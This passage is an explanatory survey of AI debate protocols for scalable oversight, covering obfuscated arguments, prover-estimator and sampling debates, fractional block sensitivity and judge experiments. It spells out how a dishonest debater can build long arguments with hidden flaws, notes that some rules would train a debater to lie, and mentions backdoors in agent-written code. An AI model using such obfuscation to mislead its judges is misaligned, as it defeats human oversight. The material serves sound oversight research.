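Challenges clearly solve the ten-doors problem, along with the parity and stalling examples. But conjunctions were only Kovařík and Carey's example of an unfair question, and other debate rules may have unfair questions of their own. Since 20 choices can cover a million parts, the number of parts is unlikely to make those questions unfair. The unfairness is more likely to come from the last step, which the judge has to check.

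Suppose one debater claims that a 300-page translation contains no mistakes. If the opponent says one sentence is mistranslated, the debate narrows to that sentence. A judge who can't read the original language still can't tell who is right. The debaters can narrow the dispute further to a single word, but they may eventually have to teach the judge some grammar, and the side whose explanation is harder to follow is again at a disadvantage.

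The designer could let debaters answer that a question is too hard to explain in the time available. A dishonest debater who was about to lose would exploit this, as they would any rule that permits a draw. Deciding whether the explanation really is too long can also be as hard as answering the original question.

A debater can also divide a claim into the wrong parts. Ten unlocked doors clearly make "all ten doors are unlocked" true, but other divisions can be incomplete. If a debater claims that a bridge is safe because it can carry its own weight, the traffic and the snow, each part may be true, but the argument leaves out the wind. An opponent who could only challenge the parts would lose. Barnes and colleagues saw dishonest debaters similarly break a problem down in a misleading way and then make claims that were individually true. The rules therefore also let debaters object to an argument's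 structure. Both debaters present their own arguments at the same time, so the honest debater isn't limited to attacking the other side's version of the problem.

### The challenger has to find the error

Every method so far relies on the opponent knowing where the false part is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume this explicitly by making their debaters all-powerful. In the debate about 1,024 features, the judge reads only 11 bits because the opponent has already examined all the features and written down the number of a false one. Binary search also requires the opponent to know which half contains the error.

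If exactly one of the 1,024 features is false and the opponent has to guess which, the opponent has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right. If the guess is wrong, the judge looks at a true feature and accepts a false conjunction. In a feature debate, a judge who thought each feature equally likely to be true or false would have rejected that conjunction even if the opponent had revealed nothing useful. Challenges thus protect true conjunctions, but a false one is rejected only if the opponent can find the flaw. Barnes and colleagues had the same problem with their rules, under which an argument stands if the opponent can't show what is wrong with it. A dishonest debater can exploit this by making an argument so large that the opponent knows it contains a mistake but can't say where.

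## What happens when the challenger cannot find the false part?

Challenges put the burden of proof on the opponent, who has to name a false part of the conjunction. A dishonest debater can exploit this by choosing a conjunction whose false part neither side can feasibly find. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument in *Debate update* (2020). Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but the honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being the wrong one.

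### The factors of RSA-2048

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Fast tests can show that a number this size is composite, meaning a smaller prime divides it, but no publicly known method can find RSA-2048's factors in a feasible time. Suppose the question is whether RSA-2048 has any smaller prime factors. The honest debater reports that a test found it composite, and supports the test by claiming both that a certain lemma is true and that the lemma implies the test is always right about composite numbers. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X, so it has none at all.

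At least one of the dishonest debater's two claims must be false, and the honest debater has to say which. Barnes and Christiano argue that a debater who could reliably do this could factor the number. Taken literally, their example is too easy, because one prime factor of RSA-2048 is below its square root and the other is above it. If X is below the square root, there must be a factor above X, and if X is above the square root, there must be a factor below X. But the dishonest debater can argue that there is no factor below X and none between X and the square root. Exactly one of these claims is false, and a debater who always knew which one could find the factor by halving the range about a thousand times.

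An honest debater who doesn't know which range contains a factor has to guess. If the guess is wrong, the debate moves to a range that contains no factor, and the dishonest debater wins. If it is right, the dishonest debater splits that range again.

### Why a vague objection can't win

The honest debater could reply, "One of these two claims is wrong. I can't say which, but my argument shows that the number has a factor." This reply is true and sounds reasonable, but the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest argument, claiming that one of the two claims about the lemma is wrong and that the argument about X shows that the number has no factor.

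If the judge lets the challenger win by saying that the argument is flawed somewhere, without identifying the false step, the challenger can defeat any argument, including a sound one. Proving a conjunction then becomes as hard as in a feature debate, because the opponent again doesn't have to show anything. If the judge rejects this reply, a false conjunction is accepted whenever its flaw is well hidden. The judge would need to tell the two cases apart, and Barnes and Christiano found no general way to do so. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument that one debater calls sound and the other calls flawed. Checking individual steps rarely reveals the difference, because almost every step in an obfuscated argument is correct too.

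The judge could ask how likely the opponent would be to find a flaw if there were one. In the RSA example, the honest debater can explain that checking a proof about a test is much easier than factoring a huge number, so if the opponent can't find a mistake in the proof, there probably isn't one. Barnes and Christiano therefore don't expect this example to cause trouble in a real debate, but they worry about cases where the honest debater can't make that argument to the judge. For example, a physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may sense that one way of setting up a problem will get messy and another won't, but be unable to justify this to a layperson. Mathematicians have also believed some incorrect proofs for years, so even experts can misjudge how easily they would notice a flaw.

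### Obfuscation in debates between people

The OpenAI team ran into this problem while testing debate with human debaters and judges. Its rules already dealt with evasive answers and shifting definitions, but dishonest debaters could still build long arguments with a hidden mistake. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics question they were studying, including the puzzles about an iceberg, a ball on a string and a train on a circular track. At the early branches of these arguments, it was unclear which half contained the mistake, and there seemed to be no easier way to find it than to check every claim.

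Length and complexity didn't distinguish the dishonest arguments from the honest ones, which were also long. The team partly wrote out two honest arguments for comparison, and one already had around 30 claims with less than half of it expanded. At the lowest level of the argument, the debaters' estimates for a claim differed by at most four percentage points, about 100% versus 96%. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

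They also give a general recipe for such arguments. Suppose a dishonest debater wants to show that an unsafe building is safe, and neither debater knows whether it contains an even number of bricks. The debater makes two claims:

- The number of bricks is even.
- Either the number of bricks is odd or the building is safe.

Suppose a debater wants to argue that an unsafe building is safe. The debater can claim that the building has an even number of bricks, and that if the number is even, the building is safe. Together these claims imply that the building is safe, but one of them must be false. If the number is odd, it is the first claim, and if the number is even, it is the second. The debater can defend each claim with two more of the same kind, and after ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, of which exactly one is false. A judge would find claims about bricks absurd, so in practice the debater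 looks for a sub-claim that sounds relevant. The sub-claim should probably be true if the debater's answer is right, and have about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong.

This evidence shows that skilled people can write such arguments, but not how often the arguments win. Barnes and Christiano report no win rates for them, and the team had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Barnes wrote in 2025 that the recipe may not work for every claim. She also thought the honest debaters in these experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence instead of one long chain.

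Still, the experience changed what Barnes and Christiano expected from debate. They concluded that without the unlimited computing power that the PSPACE and NEXP results assume, a judge can trust only claims in the class MA. For these claims, somebody must be able to write down a proof of polynomial length that a fast checker, which may use random choices, can verify.

### Writing out the whole argument

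In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) design debates that work within this limit. Alice writes out her argument in steps that a person could check. As in the debates about circuits, Bob then names a faulty step and the judge checks only that one. Each debater's work grows only slightly faster than the number of steps, and the number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is. An honest debater can win with this amount of work even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

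Bob can now feasibly find the flaw by going through the steps one by one and predicting what a person would say about each. In the RSA example, the dishonest debater would have to write out a division for every candidate divisor up to the number's square root, or about 10³⁰⁸ lines. The honest debater's test and its proof are short enough to write down.

The drawback is that the side proving a conjunction again has to support every part. If there are 1,000 parts, Alice has to write out support for all of them and Bob has to read it all, though the judge checks only one step. In their later paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a significant sacrifice. For example, an AI system that writes code would have to document how and why every piece works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

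For some true answers, no one could write out an argument this way. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts can be justifiably 90% confident about many more things than they can prove to a layperson in a reasonable time. An AI system that learned to recognize a pattern from a huge number of examples may be in the same position, and could have the right answer but lose the debate because it can't write out the argument.

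Conjunctions also cause problems when people disagree about individual steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues adapt doubly-efficient debate to this case. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study because of its methods. She has to estimate the probability, say 75%, that a person would agree the study is clearly flawed. If Bob disputes her estimate, the judge asks multiple people and compares their answers with it.

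Small errors in these estimates can add up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number K, defined so that if the chance of approval changes by at most δ at every step, the chance of the final verdict changes by at most Kδ. The number of human answers the judge needs grows with K², so the method saves work only if K is much smaller than the square root of T. For a conjunction of T separate human judgments, K can be as large as T. If each of 1,000 steps has a 99.9% chance of approval instead of 100%, the chance that all of them pass falls to 37%. The judge would then need on the order of a million answers, so it would be easier to check all 1,000 steps. The protocol's constants are also far from practical, since even with K = 1 it requires about 20 million answers about the disputed step.

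### Letting the opponent be unsure

Prover-estimator debate keeps the idea of following one path through a large argument, but no longer requires the opponent to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely they are to be true, and Alice then has to show that he got a probability wrong. The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is "yes".
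2. Alice says whether Bob's latest estimate is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few sub-claims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims. Together, these imply a new probability for the claim that Alice broke up.
4. If the new probability differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction Alice named, she gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses.
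5. Alice chooses a sub-claim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 for it.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge decides whether the last sub-claim is true. Alice gains or loses according to how far off Bob's estimate was and whether she named the right direction.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Alice also gets a small reward at the start, which is larger on average when Bob gives her answer a higher probability. The rewards grow from round to round, so being right at the end can make up for earlier losses.

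Suppose Alice's argument has ten parts, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob says that the whole argument has no chance of being right, that exactly one part is false, and that each part has a 90% chance of being true. These estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing in step 4. If she picks a part and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so her average gain is zero.

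Bob has in effect said that one of the ten parts is wrong, but that he can't say which. Unlike before, he is penalized if all ten are true, because Alice can pick any of them, say that 90% is too low, and gain 0.1 every time.

### Completeness, soundness and stability

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about this protocol. The first, completeness, means that an honest Alice can secure a minimum expected reward whatever Bob does. Let d be the number of times she breaks up a claim, and let ρ be the limit on how fragile her argument may be. If she knows the answer to every sub-claim she uses and her argument stays within that limit, she can expect a reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹.

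Soundness means that Alice can't do well by giving false answers. For every strategy she might use, there is a Bob with not much more computing power who keeps her average reward to at most

P(Alice's answer is correct) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η is a small tolerance. If Alice answers 80% of questions correctly, this Bob can hold her to about 80% of the reward for always being right.

Completeness depends on stability. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρε probability of error whenever each sub-claim has at most an ε probability of error. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, two thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion follows the majority. A quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to reverse that majority. To deny the conclusion entirely, Bob must therefore give each favorable study, on average, at least a 25% chance of being wrong.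 This makes the argument 4-stable, however many studies there are.

The paper's 23 July 2026 revision corrects the definition of stability and an error in the main theorem. The 2025 version let Bob estimate the probability of each sub-claim assuming the earlier ones were true, but the corrected definition uses each sub-claim's probability on its own. If each part of a ten-part conjunction has a 90% chance of being true given that all the earlier ones are, the conjunction has a 35% chance. The conjunction may have no chance if the 90% applies to each part on its own, because exactly one part, equally likely to be any of the ten, may always be false.

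A true conjunction of q parts therefore needs ρ = q, because Bob can deny the whole claim while being off by only 1/q on each part. A false conjunction needs only ρ = 1, because Bob can't call it true without being just as wrong about the false part. With ten parts, ρ is 10 for a true conjunction and 1 for a false one, matching the number of doors each side had to show in the feature debate. The protocol brings back part of the old imbalance, but now the side proving the conjunction gets a smaller reward instead of having to show more.

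Suppose Alice has a correct argument with 1,000 steps, which she breaks into ten parts three times in a row, and the designer has set ρ to 4. If Bob is honest, her reward is 1/256, or about 0.004. If he insists that exactly one unknown step is wrong, he ends up giving the last step a 99.9% chance of being right, and Alice gets only 0.001, so Bob does better by lying. If one step really were wrong and neither debater could find it, Bob would give the same estimates and Alice would average zero. With this strategy, Bob leaves Alice only 0.001 more for a true conjunction than for a false one.

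The designer can restore the guarantee by setting ρ to 10. But the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρᵈ, which is now 1,000 instead of 64. Picking steps at random would take about as many debates. Breaking the argument in half ten times doesn't help either, because ρ is then 2 and 2¹⁰ is again about 1,000. Prover-estimator debate can therefore still handle long conjunctions, but it offers little benefit for them.

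Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that many important questions will fall into one of two groups. Scientific claims supported by a lot of noisy evidence may have stable arguments, and a program could check mathematical proofs, in which every step matters. This would cover some conjunctions, but a claim such as "every decision in this research project was reasonable" has many parts and no program to check them.

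### Does this only make debate less useful?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say they need stability only for usefulness, not for safety. The soundness result doesn't assume stability, so Alice can't gain from a false argument by making it fragile, though she may go unrewarded for a true but fragile one. The developer also knows what reward to expect if training succeeds, so a lower reward means that training has failed.

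The theorem supports this defense, but soundness alone is easy to achieve. A judge who rejected every long conjunction would never accept a false one. Barnes made a similar point in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a shorter account of the protocol. She had always seen obfuscated arguments as a completeness problem, since a judge could avoid being fooled by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated. In her view, the protocol doesn't solve the examples from 2020. She said the 2025 definition of stability ruled out conjunctive arguments altogether.

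The soundness result also requires Bob to know roughly what Alice knows. If Alice knows which of her ten parts is false and Bob doesn't, she can pick one of the other nine, say that 90% is too low, and gain 0.1 every time. When a reader raised this possibility, Irving replied that the protocol assumes that the two models are similar and that Bob can see Alice's reasoning or context. He expected it to fail if Alice were a much stronger or very different model. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, unlike that of the sampling protocol that Li and colleagues designed later.

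Even when the two models are similar, the theorem shows only that a good enough Bob exists. The proof builds him by repeatedly correcting his estimates, but each correction requires the true answers, which nobody has in practice. A developer therefore has to hope that ordinary training will find a Bob this good. The bound on his size also grows by a factor of eight for every extra sub-claim, so Alice can break a claim into only a few parts at a time.

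In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train both debaters on questions about long reading passages, using models with one to eight billion parameters. Bob's estimates didn't reliably improve, and his accuracy with the smallest model stayed around 60%. Alice's average reward was mostly negative or close to zero, and her sub-claims sometimes had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn, and say the failure isn't merely due to scale. Their experiment can't establish that, because the models were small and the debates shallow. They didn't test obfuscated arguments, so the results show that training can fail before obfuscation becomes a problem.

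Trying to make the protocol more useful can make it less safe. Alice can make a fragile argument stable by offering several pieces of evidence for each claim and letting the majority decide. This works only if the pieces are independent. Five reports that a door is unlocked are little better evidence than one if they all come from the same caretaker. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that with this technique, safety does depend on independence, which the protocol doesn't check.

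A developer may also need to establish a true conjunction for safety, for example that none of the changes an AI agent made to a program contains a backdoor. If debate can't confirm this, the developer can refuse to use the program and lose only the benefit of using it. But a developer under pressure to use it may rely on a weaker check instead. Buhl and colleagues list a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things their safety case for debate still needs.

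## How many random checks does a conjunction need?

An opponent who knows that an argument contains a mistake but can't find it can still pick a part at random and have the judge check it. If one of 20 doors is locked, a random pick finds it one time in 20. The odds are better for some other claims. Suppose an AI agent says an assumption in its research is justified because 40 of the 60 published studies on the subject support it, and everyone agrees that a majority is enough. If the agent's conclusion is wrong, at most 30 studies really support the assumption, so at least ten of the 40 don't. A random pick from the 40 finds a study that doesn't support it at least a quarter of the time.

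Li and colleagues built a debate protocol on this observation, in which the challenger has to understand how the parts of an argument fit together but doesn't have to know which parts are false. Li and colleagues also calculated how many checks such a debate needs, which gives a new measure of how much harder a conjunction is to prove than to deny.

### How well can an argument hide a mistake?

Suppose Alice breaks a claim into parts and labels each part true or false, so that the labels together imply her answer. If her answer is wrong, some of her labels must be wrong, and correcting them would reverse the answer. To make the wrong labels hard to find, she can choose at random which parts to mislabel. Fractional block sensitivity measures how well this works. If it equals ρ, the best she can do is keep each label's chance of being wrong to at most 1/ρ.

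The exact definition starts from a rule that turns labels into an answer, such as "all parts must be true", and from a particular list of labels. A sensitive block is a set of labels that would change the answer if you switched all of them. Give each sensitive block B a weight w_B of at least zero. Fractional block sensitivity is the solution to this linear program:

maximize Σ w_B, so that for every part i, the blocks containing i have a total weight of at most 1.

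Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same solution. Here, the dual gives each part i a weight t_i of at least zero:

minimize Σ t_i, so that the parts in every sensitive block have a total weight of at least 1.

The first program describes Alice's best way to hide mistakes, and the second describes the best way for Bob, the challenger, to look for them. Bob should pick part i with probability t_i divided by the sum of all the t_i. If both programs can reach the same number, that number is the solution.

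In a true conjunction of n parts, switching the label of any one part makes the whole claim false, so each part is a sensitive block on its own. Giving each of these blocks a weight of 1 yields n in the first program, and giving each part a weight of 1 yields n in the second, so the fractional block sensitivity is n.

With 40 of 60 studies in favor, Alice loses her majority if ten of the 40 turn out not to support her, because a tie isn't a majority. Bob can give each of the 40 a weight of 1/10, for a total of 4. Alice's best strategy is to pick ten of the 40 at random, which gives each a 1/4 chance of being wrong, so the answer is 4. If she claims that 50 of 99 studies support her, a single mistake reverses the majority, so each of the 50 is a sensitive block on its own and the answer is 50.

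A conjunction with a false part has only one sensitive block, because the only way to make the claim true is to switch all the false labels at once. That block has a weight of at most 1, so the fractional block sensitivity is 1. For the ten fire doors, fractional block sensitivity is 10 for "all the doors are unlocked" and 1 for "at least one door is locked", the same values that stability gave.

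The two measures don't always agree. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) explains that a certificate is a set of features that includes at least one member of every sensitive block. Fractional block sensitivity allows partial weights, so it can be much smaller:

| What Alice claims, and what is true | Smallest certificate | Fractional block sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- |
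| All 20 doors are unlocked, and they are | 20 | 20 |
| At least one of 20 doors is locked, and one is | 1 | 1 |
| At least 19 of 20 doors are unlocked, and all 20 are | 19 | 10 |
| Most of 60 studies agree, and 40 do | 31 | 4 |
| Most of 99 studies agree, and 50 do | 50 | 50 |
| An odd number of 20 switches are up, and 7 are | 20 | 20 |

Allowing one exception among the 20 doors shortens the certificate by only one door but halves the fractional block sensitivity. If the claim "at least 19 are unlocked" is false, at least two doors are locked, so a random pick is at least twice as likely to find a locked door as it would be if only one were locked.

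We can also read the measure as a number of checks. *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures* (2013), by Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan, describes a checker who looks at each part i with probability t_i. For the 60 studies, this checker looks at each of the 40 favorable ones with probability 1/10, or four on average. If ten of them are bad, the checker finds at least one 65% of the time. For a true conjunction, every t_i is 1, so the checker looks at every part.

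### The sampling protocol

Before the debate, the designer chooses a limit ρ on fractional block sensitivity and a number of rounds d. Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed that an argument is ρ-stable, as prover-estimator debate requires, exactly when it stays within this limit. The new protocol works as follows:

1. Alice answers the question.
2. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims and labels each one true or false. If the labels don't imply her answer under the agreed rule, she loses.
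3. Bob calculates the fractional block sensitivity at Alice's labels. If it is above ρ, he wins.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with the probabilities from the dual program. Alice now has to defend her label for it, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4.
5. After d rounds, the judge checks the last sub-claim. Alice wins if her label is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

Alice can break up a claim only in ways that fit a simple rule for combining labels, which the parties agree on at the start. The judge must be able to see that correct labels lead to the correct answer.

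An honest Alice always wins, whatever Bob does, if she knows the right labels and can keep every step of her argument within the limit. Bob also has a fixed strategy that works against any Alice. Alice gains nothing from knowing where the flaw is when Bob doesn't, because Bob chooses which sub-claim to pursue. In prover-estimator debate, however, Bob's best estimates depend on Alice's strategy, and she can use that knowledge to exploit him.

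Suppose Alice's answer is wrong. Her labels imply the wrong answer and the correct labels would imply the right one, so the labels she got wrong form a sensitive block. In the dual program, the parts in this block have a total weight of at least 1, and all parts together weigh at most ρ. Bob therefore picks a wrong label with probability at least 1/ρ. If he does, Alice has to defend another false statement, and the same reasoning applies in the next round. If she tries to avoid this with a more fragile argument, she loses in step 3. After d rounds, the judge finds her defending a false statement with probability at least 1/ρᵈ.

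If a debate has two rounds and every breakdown is a conjunction of 20 parts, the full argument has 400 statements at the bottom, and Bob may have only a 1 in 400 chance of reaching the false one. If every breakdown is instead a two-thirds majority of 60 parts, there are 3,600 statements at the bottom, but Bob's chance of reaching a false one is at least 1 in 16. The larger argument therefore takes a twenty-fifth as many debates to test.

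Since an honest Alice never loses, the developer can repeat the debate and reject her answer after a single loss. To catch a false answer with 95% probability, the developer needs 47 debates for the majorities and 1,197 for the conjunctions. For the conjunctions, checking all 400 statements once would take less work.

These figures assume that the judge is always right about the last statement. If the judge makes a random mistake in 1% of checks, an honest Alice would lose about 12 of the 1,197 debates about conjunctions. A dishonest one might lose about 15, and that difference is too small to tell them apart reliably. In the 47 debates about majorities, an honest Alice would lose about 0.5 on average and a dishonest one at least 3.3. Long conjunctions therefore require more checks and a more accurate judge than majorities do.

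### Could a better protocol use fewer checks?

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better under their assumptions. They let an honest Bob work with the judge and show both of them Alice's whole argument, including every statement at the bottom. The two can choose which statements to check as they go and ask Alice anything.

Suppose Bob and the judge check m of the 400 statements in a conjunction. Some statement then has at most an m in 400 chance of being checked. If that statement were false instead of true, the right answer would change, but they would notice only if they checked it. The general proof replaces the single statement with a sensitive block. If every breakdown has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ, some block has a probability of at most m/ρᵈ of being found in m checks.

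Bob and the judge therefore need at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ checks to be right with probability 1 − ε whether or not the claim is true. With an error rate of 5%, that is 360 checks for the two rounds of 20-part conjunctions and 15 for the two rounds of two-thirds majorities. As in prover-estimator debate, splitting a conjunction into smaller steps doesn't help.

This is consistent with the earlier result that a judge can settle a conjunction of 1,024 features by reading 11 bits, because the 11 bits don't include Bob's work. The new bound includes the human judgments that Bob has to find out or predict, as well as those the judge makes.

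The proof relies on two assumptions that may not hold in practice. The first is that every statement at the bottom requires a different check. If a single switch unlocks all 20 doors and the judge can see its position, one check is enough. The second is that human judgment is a black box, so Bob and the judge can learn a person's answer to a question only by asking that person, and they learn nothing from it about other questions. But real judgments often follow patterns. Someone who knows that a caretaker usually unlocks either all the doors or none could make fewer checks, but would be wrong on a day when the caretaker missed one.

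Li and colleagues say that further progress depends on weakening the black-box assumption. Some classical proof systems do much better by using the code of the computation they check, but Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could read the "code" of human judgment. They also wonder whether Bob could exploit his ability to solve the same problems as Alice, which their protocol doesn't use.

### Random checks without an opponent

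If Bob only has to pick statements at random, the judge might not need him. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, designed such protocols with a single AI system, called the prover. They object that debate needs two equally capable systems, one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. One of their examples is a long legal contract in which a person would have to judge every passage.

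The method requires the computation to be ε-robust, meaning that its result stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the human answers change. The prover first lists every question it would ask a person, along with the answers. It then sends the judge a cryptographic fingerprint of the list, which prevents later changes, and a cryptographic proof that the list leads to the claimed result. The judge checks 2/ε random entries. If at most a fraction ε of the answers are wrong, the result is still right. If more are wrong, the chance that the judge misses all of them is at most 14%.

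The judge has to check only the answers that depend on human judgment. If an analysis takes a million calculations and 20 human judgments, the cryptographic proof covers the calculations. But if the conclusion depends on all 20 judgments, the judge still has to check every one. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that rules out a general method for reducing that number.

Li and colleagues point out that ε-robustness corresponds to giving every part the same weight in the dual program. This makes it less efficient than their own measure. Suppose 40 of 60 studies appear to support a claim, but ten of those 40 actually don't. A random pick from all 60 will be one of those ten a sixth of the time. Bob picks only from the 40, so he finds one a quarter of the time.

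Equal weights also remove the advantage of the side denying a conjunction. If Alice says that door 7 of 20 is locked, Bob goes straight to door 7. A judge who picks a door at random has only a 1 in 20 chance of checking it. Chen and colleagues' condition therefore treats "all 20 doors are unlocked" and "at least one is locked" as equally fragile. Their method also needs a full description of the computation in advance, while in Li and colleagues' version, Alice can break up her claim as the debate goes on.

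Chen and colleagues also show that if human answers follow a low-degree polynomial instead of being a black box, a judge needs only one check, even when the conclusion depends on every answer. Two different polynomials of degree D agree at no more than D points, so checking one random point from a vast number will almost certainly expose a prover who uses the wrong polynomial. However, most of these points don't correspond to any real question. A program can calculate their values from a database, but it is hard to see how a person could have an opinion about them.

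In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post on prover-estimator debate, Irving pointed out that mathematical extensions of this kind can always create a large amount of independent evidence for a claim. But they don't help a debater who can't work out the answers, which is why prover-estimator debate requires Alice to know the answer to every sub-claim she uses.

### Replacing a chain with redundant evidence

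An honest debater should therefore avoid arguments in which every part is indispensable. To show that all 20 doors are unlocked, Alice could present the control panel's log, a camera recording and a caretaker's report, each covering all the doors. If the judge accepts that any two of the three are enough, the fractional block sensitivity falls from 20 to 1.5. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a similar example from programming, in which an AI system could use a large set of tests to support a change to a program, so that the case for the change doesn't depend on any single test.

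The redundant evidence must support the claim as a whole. Chen and colleagues suggest making a task robust by rephrasing a question, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. Suppose Alice asks five people about each of the 20 doors and needs at least three to say it is unlocked. If one door is locked, at least three of the 100 answers are wrong, and a random check may find one only 3% of the time. The fractional block sensitivity rises from 20 to about 33, because the claim is still a conjunction of 20 parts.

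Asking five people does help with honest mistakes. If each person is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong about a given door only 0.12% of the time. The chance of being right about all 20 doors rises from 36% to 98%. This largely solves the problem of small doubts adding up, but it doesn't reduce the number of checks the judge needs.

Even that benefit disappears if the five people share a blind spot. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum post that its author says no specialist has checked, describes evidence that usually holds up but sometimes fails all at once. If all five people make the same mistake together 5% of the time, the majority is also wrong 5% of the time. Each person tested alone would show the same 5% error rate, so those tests wouldn't reveal the shared blind spot.

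Li and colleagues' guarantee doesn't require the pieces of evidence to be independent, but it covers only whether Alice's labels are right, not whether the agreed rule is a good one. If all 60 studies use the same faulty dataset, each may appear to support a false assumption, and Bob could check every study and find nothing wrong with Alice's labels. The judge has to notice the shared dataset before agreeing that a majority is enough.

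Some true claims, such as that a program has no bugs, may have no redundant argument. Passing 1,000 tests is good evidence that the program works on most inputs, but the tests could all miss a backdoor that responds to one rare phrase. The judge therefore shouldn't accept a rule that infers the absence of bugs from passing a majority of tests. Unless another program can prove the code correct, somebody has to check every part.

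It can also be unclear what independent evidence would look like. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Jacob Pfau proposed testing debaters on whether a textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. Only the debaters can see the textbook's proof, not the judge. A dishonest debater could present a different, valid proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau didn't know what would count as independent evidence that one proof is more natural than another.

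A redundant argument can also need more random checks than a conjunction if it is too deep. Barnes argued in the same discussion that stability trades off against compactness, and that what matters is how quickly the judge learns which debater is dishonest. A 20-part conjunction that the judge can check directly needs 20 checks, while three rounds of two-thirds majorities need 4³, or 64.

Li and colleagues consider the ban on fragile arguments natural, because people should distrust a conclusion that depends on many uncertain judgments all being exactly right. But too low a limit can reward false answers. Suppose the limit is 4 and an analysis makes 20 assumptions, all of them justified and each supported by 40 of 60 studies. If Alice truthfully says that all 20 are justified, she loses in step 3.

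She can instead falsely deny one assumption by claiming that only 21 of its 60 studies support it, an argument that is within the limit. Of the 39 studies she labels as unsupportive, 19 do support the assumption, so Bob finds a wrong label in about half of the debates and she wins the others. A developer who repeated the debate and rejected her answer after one loss would almost certainly reject both the truth and the lie. Using single debates as a training signal would teach her to lie. Raising the limit to 20 would let the true answer win every debate, but the guaranteed chance of catching a false one would fall from 1 in 16 to 1 in 400.

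## What do experiments with human and AI judges show?

The models of debate described so far predict that judges will make more mistakes about true conjunctions than about false ones. To test this, an experiment has to count the two kinds of mistake separately. Suppose half the claims are true. One judge is right about 70% of the true claims and 70% of the false ones. Another is right about 40% of the true claims and all of the false ones. Both are right 70% of the time overall, but only the second makes more mistakes about true claims than about false ones.

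Experiments on debate usually report overall accuracy, but most of their evidence about the burden of proof comes from details such as which lies succeeded and why honest debaters lost.

### Digits seen through a few pixels

In the first experiment, in 2018, Irving and colleagues trained a small neural network to recognize a handwritten digit from a few random pixels. It was right 48.2% of the time with four pixels and 59.4% with six. The network then judged debates between an honest player and a liar. Both players could see the whole digit, and they took turns revealing pixels to the network. The liar had to name a false digit before the first move. For each image, the researchers ran debates on all nine possible lies, and the honest player won only if none of the lies succeeded. The honest player won 85.2% of the time with four pixels and 88.9% with six.

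In a second version, the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance and won if the judge settled on any wrong one. The honest player's win rate fell to 59.7% with four pixels and 74.4% with six. It now had to rule out nine wrong digits per debate instead of one, with the same number of pixels. Ruling out nine digits means proving a conjunction ("it isn't a 0, and it isn't a 1," and so on), so comparing the two versions comes close to testing the effect of a heavier burden on the honest side. The test isn't clean, because the liar could also change plans halfway through. Reducing the limit from six pixels to four also had a larger effect in this version, lowering the honest player's win rate by about 15 percentage points, compared with 4 when the liar had to commit to a digit.

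Most successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The judge was especially easy to convince that a 5 was an 8, or that a 4 was a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is probably because players could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, not the background. A 5 looks much like an 8 with a piece missing, and the honest player couldn't show the judge the gap. One background pixel in the right place could have refuted the lie. Rules about evidence can therefore disadvantage the side arguing that something is absent, even when its proof would be short.

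Irving and colleagues also tried a game much like Kovařík and Carey's dog-and-cat example. Each debater could reveal one pixel of a hidden photo, so a debater who didn't challenge a claim about a pixel effectively admitted that it was true. Irving and colleagues found lying in this game extremely difficult, but they played it informally and reported no win rates.

### Stories the judge hasn't read

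In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people debated questions about science fiction stories. Most of the 19 participants were students on New York University's debate team. The debaters had read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted. The stories averaged 27,700 characters, and a debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including at most 250 of quotations. Judges could end the debate after any round, and each extra round slightly reduced their score.

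The average debate lasted 2.7 rounds and showed the judge 3.5% of the story. Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates. Michael and colleagues compared this with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who has a 50% chance of defending the wrong answer. Judges were right in 74% of consultancies.

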